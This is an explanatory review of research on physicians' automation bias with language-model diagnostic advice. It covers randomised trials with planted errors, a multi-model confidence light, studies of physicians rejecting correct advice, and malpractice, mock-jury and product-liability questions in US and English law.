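*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first Lahore trial, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they chose, open a recommendation from GPT-4o for each case. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

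Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, calls for errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. In an invented example, a 61-year-old man has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is much lower in his left arm than in his right, and a blood test for heart damage is slightly raised. The recommendation diagnoses a heart attack, cites his age, the pain and the blood test, and advises blood thinners. It leaves out the difference in blood pressure between his arms, which suggests a tear in the wall of the aorta. If he has one, blood thinners could be fatal. The findings the recommendation cites are all correct, so a physician who checks only those will not notice the error.

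*Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), the trial's other registration, describes a scoring rubric that closely resembles the one in Goh and colleagues' trial. The main score therefore covers the physician's reasoning and next steps as well as the diagnosis.

| Average score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
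| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so scores probably fell further among those who read the flawed advice.

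*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* goes too far in attributing the whole drop in scores to automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, which presumably raised its scores. A physician who recognised and ignored every planted error would still have had no help on those three cases, and so could have scored lower than a physician with good advice. The trial would have needed a third group, with no advice, to separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of right advice. In the earlier trial in Pakistan, physicians without a model scored 42.6% on a similar kind of test, well below 62%. The cases and physicians may have differed too much for a direct comparison, but the figures give no reason to think that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

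The errors were also far more common than they would be with a good tool. Physicians who see an error in half their cases have reason to become suspicious. In a clinic where one answer in fifty is wrong, they might resist a smaller share of the wrong answers, though there would be far fewer of them.

### A warning light for doubtful advice

The same team then tried to help physicians tell good advice from bad. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. This time both groups received the same flawed advice, but one group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a percentage and a coloured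 light for each recommendation.

According to the registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light's color depends on the average of three confidence ratings for the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three ratings were 95%, 80% and 71%, the average would be 82% and the light would be red.

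Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The study is a preprint, and the true gain could be anywhere from trivial to large. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the result doesn't show which one helped. The light seems more likely, because the general accuracy figure is the same for every case and physicians can't use it to decide which answer to doubt.

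It is unknown whether the cues also led physicians to reject more good advice. The abstract gives only one average over all six cases, and that average could rise even if scores fell on the three sound cases. For example, the average gain would be 7.5 points if the cues raised scores by 15 points on the three flawed cases and had no effect on the sound ones. It would also be 7.5 points if the cues raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 5 on the sound ones.

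In a clinic where one recommendation in ten is wrong, the first version would raise the average score by 1.5 points and the second would lower it by 2.5. A trial in which half the advice is wrong therefore overstates the benefit of any remedy that makes physicians more sceptical. The registry entry lists comparing the effect across the light's colours as a secondary aim. Results for the correct recommendations alone would matter more to a hospital than the overall score.

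### Trusting a label against the outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experience corrects misplaced trust in an AI system without any warning. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The physician saw only whether an AI system had classified the patient as highly or poorly sensitive to a new drug, then chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

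The labels were uninformative, because patients in both groups responded the same way. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it did nothing for anyone. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
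| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Poorly sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "poorly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled poorly sensitive. Roughly seven of those 13 stayed ill but would have recovered with the drug. In the second, the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw most of them recover, yet still rated the useless drug moderately effective. Only the first experiment measured physicians' views of AI, and in it those with a more favourable view were no more influenced by the labels than others.

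It was partly reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels, because they knew nothing else about the disease and are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that the choices may reflect sensible deference as well as bias. Deference is easier to defend for the first few patients than for the ratings at the end, when each physician had seen 60 outcomes and only had to compare them.

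The experiments don't show that AI labels are especially persuasive, because no group saw the same labels from a human expert. An earlier study by the same team found a similar effect among members of the public who saw a patient classification system. The system also wasn't a language model, since it gave a label and no argument. The task was much simpler than clinical work, where physicians know the disease and the patient's history.

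Still, the result suggests that experience alone may not reveal a bad tool. In the pooled experiments discussed earlier, people who learned whether their answers were right tended to do somewhat better with AI. Here physicians received that feedback after every patient, but had to keep the tally in their heads. A hospital can keep the tally for them and show recovery rates for each label side by side. It also needs outcomes for patients whose treatment went against the label, because physicians who always follow a label never see what would have happened otherwise.

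### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians in the nephrology trial and at Penda's clinics seem to have lost more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Two studies of image-reading systems, which are not language models, give more detail on what happens when clinicians reject advice.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 31.7%. Rejections therefore accounted for 71 of the 87 wrong final answers after a disagreement, although the AI was not necessarily right in all 71 cases. Professors rejected advice more often than residents did,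 but their rejections were no more reliable than those of senior residents. Professors were right in 11 of 26 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar result for diagnosing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. They changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after a correct suggestion in only 8.3%.

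In both studies, clinicians also sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the AI agreed with it, a mistake that the usual two rates don't count. In the ear study, clinicians changed 46 right answers to wrong ones, and the AI had agreed with the right answer in 33 of those cases. In the oesophagus study, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was also correct. Neither result has an obvious explanation, but perhaps reconsidering a case makes clinicians doubt their first answer, whatever the AI advises. Hospitals that ask physicians to reconsider every answer should count how many correct answers are changed to wrong ones.

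People vary widely in how much they tend to accept wrong AI advice or reject correct advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting those less. It contrasts this with a 2025 image-reading study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and mostly kept their own answers. A general instruction to be more careful might help the nurses but would probably make the dermatologists worse. A hospital should therefore measure which error its clinicians tend to make before it chooses a remedy.

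### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Confidence displays.** The coloured light has the best evidence so far, because physicians did better with it in a randomised trial with planted errors. Its value depends on whether the signal is right about the particular case, since a green light on a wrong answer would presumably make physicians less likely to question it. Visual explanations have done less well. *AI Consilium* cites a vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations. A trial registered at the University of California, San Francisco will test displays of uncertainty with about 100 participants and will include cases with misleading advice.

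The format of a model's answer also affects how often physicians follow a wrong one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians read radiology cases with a language model's help. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses still followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, even though the list offered alternatives. Those who saw the standard answer or step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases. Some physicians might have made the same mistakes alone, so these percentages may overstate the influence of the advice.

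**A second model as critic.** The light already uses other models as critics, since two of the three models that rate each answer come from other developers. A second model helps only when it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. The Lahore team deliberately wrote the errors into the advice, and other models may spot such errors more easily than those language models tend to make themselves, so the trial may overstate how well critics would do in practice. A person can also be the second reviewer. A physician interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* described a department where an assistant and a senior physician both review findings. This takes more staff time, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

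Physicians in the first Lahore trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone took it. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. Training probably works better if trainees practise on realistic errors and then learn which ones they missed, but neither Lahore trial tested this.

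There is only weak direct evidence that writing their own answer first helps people resist wrong advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, compared showing people advice during the task with showing it after they had given their own answer. In cases where advice was shown, people who had answered first were less likely to agree with correct advice, and there was no clear difference for wrong advice. This result reversed when the analysis included people who had already reached the AI's answer themselves, so the experiment doesn't clearly favour either arrangement.

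Requiring a physician to write why she agrees with the model's answer is meant to stop her approving it with one click. Neither Lahore trial tested this requirement. It could easily become a formality, because the model's answer already contains reasons she can copy. It would be better to ask her which finding in the patient's case counts most against the answer. In the invented case of chest pain, that would send her back to the blood pressure readings. She should also have to give a reason when she rejects advice, because if only agreement takes extra work, a hurried physician has an incentive to disagree.

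### Does heavy use erode the skill that review needs?

All these remedies depend on the physician being able to recognise a wrong answer. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* distinguishes losing a skill (deskilling) from never acquiring it (never-skilling) and from learning the wrong lesson from an AI's mistakes (mis-skilling).

The clearest evidence of deskilling comes from imaging. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so other changes over the same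 period could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from working through a diagnosis.

The evidence on language models is mostly opinion. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may weaken their reasoning if they use models just to get answers, but the warnings it cites come from viewpoint articles and surveys. Physicians worry about this too. One told interviewers for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that they "simply wouldn't check it anymore". AHRQ adds that people remember less of what they did not write themselves, so a physician could know her patients less well if a model drafts her notes.

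Relying on a model probably weakens trainees' ability to notice wrong answers more than it weakens experienced physicians'. A specialist with twenty years of practice can compare the model's answer with cases she remembers, even if some of her skill fades. A resident who has consulted a model on every difficult case may never build up that experience. Her answers with the model would be good, so she could seem competent until the model made a mistake she couldn't recognize.

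A hospital can check for skill loss by having physicians answer a few cases each year without a model and comparing their results with earlier ones. The answers they give before seeing a model's advice are a poor substitute, because physicians may try less hard when they know help is coming, as clinicians in the nephrology trial perhaps did.

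## When the physician follows or overrules the model: negligence and juries

In the trials, physicians sometimes accepted wrong advice and often rejected correct advice. If either mistake harms a patient, the patient can sue the physician for negligence. The court then has to decide whether a competent physician could reasonably have done what the physician did, not just whether the physician or the model was right. Legal scholars disagree about how much the model's advice should count.

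### What the patient has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. In the hypothetical case, a junior doctor followed an AI system's advice and sent home a man with chest pain, who then had a heart attack. She owed him a duty of care once she began treating him, and the heart attack is the damage. The lawyers would mostly argue about breach and causation.

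To prove a breach, the man must show that her care fell below the standard for a doctor in her post who knew of the same symptoms and test results. To prove causation, he must show that competent care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If admission to hospital prevents the heart attack in only 40% of patients like him, he normally loses, even if she was careless.

Expert witnesses usually prove the standard of care. In the United States, each side hires its own experts, and a lay jury decides whom to believe. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter. American courts traditionally asked what physicians customarily do. Some now ask what a reasonable physician would do, which lets a jury find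 a common practice careless.

English law combines the two questions. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces this to two cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because he had received no muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to give one, and the defendants won because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that lacks one. Judges also rely heavily on clinical guidelines. Following a guideline is strong evidence of reasonable care, and a doctor who departs from one needs to explain why.

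According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute divides the responsibility.

### Eight possible outcomes

In a 2019 JAMA article, the law scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen examined how existing US law would apply to a physician with an AI adviser. Their example is a woman with ovarian cancer who needs chemotherapy. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) later used a version in which the standard dose is 900 mg every three weeks and the model recommends either that dose or 4,500 mg. The table assumes that one of the two doses suits this patient and the other injures her.

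| The model recommends | Is it right? | The physician | Result | Is she likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg (standard) | Yes | follows it | Patient does well | No, there is no injury |
| 900 mg (standard) | Yes | gives 4,500 mg | Injury | Yes, she departed from standard care |
| 900 mg (standard) | No | follows it | Injury | No, she gave standard care |
| 900 mg (standard) | No | gives 4,500 mg | Patient does well | No, there is no injury |
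| 4,500 mg (non-standard) | Yes | follows it | Patient does well | No, there is no injury |
| 4,500 mg (non-standard) | Yes | gives 900 mg | Injury | No, she gave standard care |
| 4,500 mg (non-standard) | No | follows it | Injury | Yes, she departed from standard care |
| 4,500 mg (non-standard) | No | gives 900 mg | Patient does well | No, there is no injury |

The physician is liable in only two of the eight cases, those where she gave the non-standard dose and it injured the patient. Her liability never depends on what the model recommended. A patient who has no claim against her may still have one against the developer or the hospital.

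This gives physicians a reason to keep to customary care even when they believe the model. Suppose the model recommends the higher dose for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A physician who follows it injures 10 patients and could be liable to all 10, while one who gives everyone the standard dose injures 90 and is liable to none. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool". They also pointed out that using it this way wastes much of its value.

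The problem is probably smaller for language models than this example suggests, because much of what they recommend is standard care. If a model reminds a physician of a guideline she forgot, or suggests a common diagnosis she missed, following the advice brings her closer to what her colleagues would do. The law then gives her a reason to accept good advice. The conflict arises when the model recommends something few physicians would do, such as an unusual dose or an unapproved use of a drug.

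The table also assumes one standard treatment, but often there are several. The management cases in the GPT-4 trials had several defensible answers, and a physician who chooses any of them is fairly safe from liability. For a diagnosis, the standard of care is mostly about the process, such as taking a proper history and ordering the obvious tests. A physician who does all that can be wrong without being negligent.

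### If consulting a model becomes customary

Two of the outcomes in the table could change as more physicians use models. Physicians who injure a patient by following a model's non-standard advice might gain a defence, and those who injure a patient by rejecting such advice might become liable. Price and colleagues expected the defence to come well before the new liability, according to HealthExec, a trade news site.

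The reason is a rule in many US states that protects physicians who practise as a respectable minority of their colleagues do. Once a respectable minority follows the model's unusual recommendations, the rule protects a physician who does the same. It also protects a physician who keeps to the older treatment, until hardly any competent physician would ignore the model.

That point is some way off for most clinical decisions, since few of the physicians in the AMA survey used AI to help with diagnosis. Custom will presumably change task by task, and faster where a professional society recommends a tool or a regulator clears it. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024), points out that older decision-support software has prevented injuries and malpractice claims, so courts may eventually regard refusing to adopt new tools as harmful in itself.

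Even if physicians had a duty to consult a model, they would not have a duty to obey it. No competent physician would follow a model's recommendation to give penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy to it. It is harder to decide whether she should defer to a model that is right more often than she is. Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once they are demonstrably better than doctors. Berz replies that better statistics alone should not create a duty to use or follow a system, because the law judges a doctor by what a person in her position could reasonably understand and act on.

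She also argues that a good average can hide poor results for minority groups. For example, a model that is right for 95% of majority-group patients and 70% of minority-group patients is right 90% of the time overall if the minority is a fifth of all patients. A physician who is right 80% of the time in both groups should usually defer to the model for the majority and doubt it for the minority, but can't do so unless someone has measured its accuracy in each group. Berz would therefore require doctors to use or rely on a system only when an institution has validated it and they have enough information to judge its output.

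This limit is sensible, but it leaves some avoidable harm without a remedy. Under Berz's approach, physicians who rejected correct advice, as some did in the nephrology trial, would rarely be negligent unless their hospital had endorsed the tool and told them how reliable it was. English courts have sometimes been stricter about other technology. According to Berz, the court in the 1999 case *Marriott v West Midlands* was willing to find it indefensible not to refer a patient for available tests when the risk was small but the possible harm was serious.

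### What courts have decided so far

Physicians will find few decided cases to guide them. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, searched for court decisions about injuries from AI and found so few that they widened the search to ordinary software, inside and outside health care. In a policy brief on the same work, Guha and Mello report reviewing 803 cases and studying 51 decisions about physical injuries in detail.

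Mello told Scope, Stanford Medicine's blog, that the signals about AI were "pretty faint" but that the software cases gave some sense of how courts would approach it. She and Guha judge a tool's legal risk by how likely the model is to make an error, how likely a person or another system is to catch it, how much harm an uncaught error would do, and how likely the injured patient is to receive compensation. A draft letter to an insurer is low-risk by most of these measures. A recommended dose of a blood thinner for a patient going home that afternoon is much riskier, because a mistake could cause a serious bleed before anyone notices.

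In an earlier commentary, summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello and Guha advised physicians to use chatbots only to supplement more traditional guidance, because the chatbots' medical advice was not yet highly accurate. That reason is weaker now that the models have improved a great deal. Their recommendation still fits the law, since a physician who also checked a guideline has better evidence of reasonable care than one who only asked a chatbot.

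More recently, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article from November, cited experts who say there are few precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. Earlier that month, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) described a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities that wasn't a language model. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

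Neither article mentions a ruling on a physician's use of a language model, though a court may have made one. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, often confidentially, and those that reach trial can take years. A claim over an answer a chatbot gave in 2025 could easily still be in progress.

### Mock jurors and treatment advice

Because so few cases exist, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Tobia and colleagues tested the cancer example on 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each read one of four versions, in which the AI system recommended the standard or the non-standard dose and the physician accepted or rejected that advice. The patient came to harm in all four. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded about a third of the responses, mostly because people had failed comprehension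 questions, but the results were similar with everyone included.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in 2023–24 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' judgments matter because German courts rely on medical experts rather than juries.

| Average rating of the decision (7 = most reasonable) | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
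|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard advice, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard advice, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Non-standard advice, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper misprints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07. Its other figures imply about 6.1.)

None of the four groups rated physicians who rejected the non-standard dose clearly better than those who accepted it. They would have done so if they judged physicians only by standard care, as in the table of eight outcomes. US adults in the 2020 study slightly preferred the physician who accepted the non-standard dose. All four groups gave their lowest rating to the physician who went against both custom and the AI system by rejecting standard advice.

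Tobia and colleagues conclude that people give weight to both custom and the AI's advice, and that tort law may encourage physicians to use AI tools. I am more cautious about the size of the effect, because rejecting standard advice lowered the physician's score by 1.9 points among US adults in 2020 but by only 0.7 in 2023.

The claim that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice are "statistically equivalent" is also weaker than it sounds, because the test ruled out only differences of more than half a standard deviation, roughly 0.8 points on this scale.

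The story also described an approved system that the hospital used routinely. Participants might be much less forgiving of a physician who used an unusual dose suggested by a chatbot on her own phone. Unlike real jurors, they heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with each other.

### Mock jurors and missed findings on scans

Experiments led by researchers at Brown University produced a harsher result for physicians who overrule AI. The experiments used simulated trials and concerned software that reads medical images, not language models.

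For a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI, Bernstein and colleagues recruited 1,334 US adults. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible damage, and 682 read about one who had missed a lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers randomly assigned each reader to one of five versions. According to Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, participants answered a single yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. The percentages below come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

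| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also found nothing, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

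The share siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had flagged the brain bleed than when the story involved no AI. For lung cancer, the difference was 13.5 points. A radiologist who missed the same thing as the AI fared about as well as one who had no AI.

Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case. In the lung cancer case it lowered the figures by only 6 or 7 points, and with roughly 135 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that people may think of AI as "magic", and that learning about its mistakes makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

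That explanation is plausible, but jurors could blame a radiologist more after a flag even if they don't think AI is magic. The flag showed him where to look, so missing the bleed afterwards is arguably a worse mistake. The flag also suggests that the bleed was visible. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on a similar problem without AI: once someone points out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it too, and they struggle to excuse the specialist who missed it.

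The error rates are also less favourable to the radiologist than participants seem to have thought. If half of the AI's flags are wrong, a flagged scan has a 50% chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. The 1% figure is a better excuse, because it means that a scan the AI has cleared rarely contains a bleed.

A follow-up study in Nature Health in March 2026 tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it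 twice.

The 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study. Reading twice may therefore remove most of the extra blame, though comparing separate experiments is risky. This result gives physicians a legal reason to form their own answer before they see the model's. But the radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times, and the patient suffered the same injury. Participants assigned less blame because the procedure was careful, and that procedure may or may not catch more bleeds in practice.

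Overruling correct AI advice increased blame in the scan experiment but made little difference in the chemotherapy experiment when the advice was non-standard. A likely reason is that the oncologist who rejected the unusual dose was still providing standard care, while the radiologist relied only on his own reading, which was wrong. If the same holds for language models, dismissing a correct and ordinary diagnosis would increase a physician's blame more than declining an unusual treatment would. These studies did not test either case with a language model.

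### Does the law expect superhuman judgement?

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins argued in JAMA Health Forum that physicians face an almost superhuman task because hospitals expect them both to rely on AI to reduce errors and to know when to override it. As Bettelheim reports, the researchers say that people see the human operator as controlling the technology, so responsibility shifts unduly to the physician. They add that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

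*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes a similar complaint from Medical Protection, a UK organisation that defends doctors against claims. The organisation warns that a doctor could be accused of negligence for rejecting good advice or for following bad advice. The doctor could then become a liability sink, someone who is legally blamed for the errors of a system they have little control over.

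The trials suggest that physicians can't reliably tell a model's good advice from its bad advice, even after training in how to use it. No physician could meet a legal standard that required judging every answer correctly.

But the law requires reasonable care, and a physician can take reasonable care and still choose wrongly. The more serious worry is that jurors who know how the case ended will treat a wrong choice as a careless one. The scan experiments give some support to this, although AI added to an existing problem, since more than half the participants blamed the radiologist even with no AI in the story.

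If real juries behave like the participants in these experiments, physicians are mostly under pressure to follow the AI. Participants blamed the radiologist more for contradicting a correct AI, but not for missing something the AI had also missed. In the experiment on non-standard advice, participants rated physicians who accepted the advice and harmed a patient about as reasonable as those who rejected it. Participants in the studies of scans were asked only about the radiologist, so the results don't show whether they would have preferred to blame the developer.

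Pressure to follow AI could help or harm patients. Physicians in several trials lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, so some would do better by deferring more often. But Baird, a co-author of both scan studies, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe, and that patients bear them through extra scans, tests and anxiety. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on how often the AI's flags are wrong. If half of its flags for brain bleeds are real, checking all of them is clearly sensible. But checking every flag could do more harm than good when only one in 50 is real and the follow-up test is an invasive biopsy.

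A physician who overrules a model can reduce her legal risk by reaching her own answer first, looking again when the model disagrees, and writing down the finding that decided the matter. English courts already expect doctors who depart from a guideline to explain why, and they may well come to expect the same of doctors who reject advice from a system their hospital has endorsed. Berz adds that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information under its control. A record of what the model recommended therefore matters too, because without it neither side can show what the physician knew when she decided.

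## When the fault lies with the developer or the hospital

A physician who took reasonable care is not liable for a model's mistake. Her patient then has to claim against the developer or the hospital, or bear the loss himself.

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that recommends drug doses from patients' records. A faulty update makes it use old kidney test results even when the record contains newer ones. The tool recommends a full dose of a blood thinner for a man whose kidneys failed last week. His physician prescribes it, and he has a serious bleed. A court might well find her careless for not checking his latest results, but assume it accepts that a competent physician could have relied on the tool. The man can still blame the developer for the update and the hospital for using the tool. Whether a claim against either succeeds depends on what he can prove, what the contract says and which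 country he lives in.

### Claims against the developer

Product liability is a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product. Under strict product liability, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless.

In many US states, a patient who blames a product's design has to show that a safer design was feasible. That should be fairly easy for the man with kidney failure, because the tool used the right test result before the update. Showing this is much harder when a language model outputs a made-up dose. All such models make some errors, so one wrong answer doesn't show that the design was bad. The patient's experts would have to argue that the developer should have, for example, checked every dose against a drug database or tuned the model to flag uncertain answers. Kalai and colleagues' work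 on hallucination might help with the second argument, since it implies that developers could reduce guessing.

Evidence is another obstacle. *AI Arriving?*, an article by the English law firm Capsticks, warns that patients will struggle to find out how a system reached its answer. Developers treat much of that information as commercially sensitive, and the patient may need several kinds of expert, which is expensive. Experts can fill some gaps by testing the tool. If they run the man's record through the same version 100 times and it recommends the full dose 95 times, he has good evidence of a fault. They can't do this if the developer has withdrawn that version or nobody kept a record of what the tool received.

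Whether software is a product is also disputed, since product liability law developed around physical goods. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a US federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a defective design claim, despite the disclaimers in the developer's terms of service. But this was an early ruling in a case unrelated to medical advice, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal court could review it.

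A patient can avoid the dispute by claiming that the developer was negligent. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group with government backing, published a legal statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. In the statement's example of software that reads scans, summarised in *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. Physicians often missed plausible errors in the trials described earlier, so a developer could not safely assume that they would catch its tool's mistakes.

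The company that makes the general-purpose model underneath a medical tool is harder to hold liable. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that such companies will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. But so many physicians now ask chatbots about treatment that a developer can hardly call that use unforeseeable. It would have a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen the particular error. In the kidney case, the fault is in the dosing tool's code, so the patient would probably have no claim against the maker of the underlying model.

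### When warning the physician is enough

Under the learned intermediary rule, a developer in the United States may be able to argue that it had to warn only the physician. The rule comes from cases about prescription drugs, where the maker tells the prescribing physician about a drug's risks and she decides what to tell the patient, because she knows his circumstances. If the warning to her was adequate, the patient can't sue the maker for failing to warn him directly.

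Etkin and Joralemon think the rule may still protect a developer whose tool advises physicians, but not one whose chatbot gives prescribing advice straight to patients. If a patient stops a medicine because of a chatbot, the advice reached him without going through a physician. They add that his physician could still be at risk of liability, because courts may come to expect her to ask whether her patients have taken advice from a chatbot.

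The rule covers only warnings, so it would not defeat a claim that the update was defective. The warning also has to be adequate. If the developer knows that its tool gets one in 20 doses wrong for patients with kidney disease, but tells physicians only that AI can make mistakes, that warning is probably not enough, because physicians can't tell from it which answers to check. Canada's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a breast implant case that the UK taskforce also cites. The manufacturer could not avoid liability by relying on the surgeon to warn the patient, because it had not told him everything it knew about ruptures.

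*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that the rule suits language models badly. The rule assumes that the physician has the training to turn a general warning into a judgement about one patient. When a model supports a wrong answer with fluent but invented evidence, the developer is better placed than a busy physician to detect the problem.

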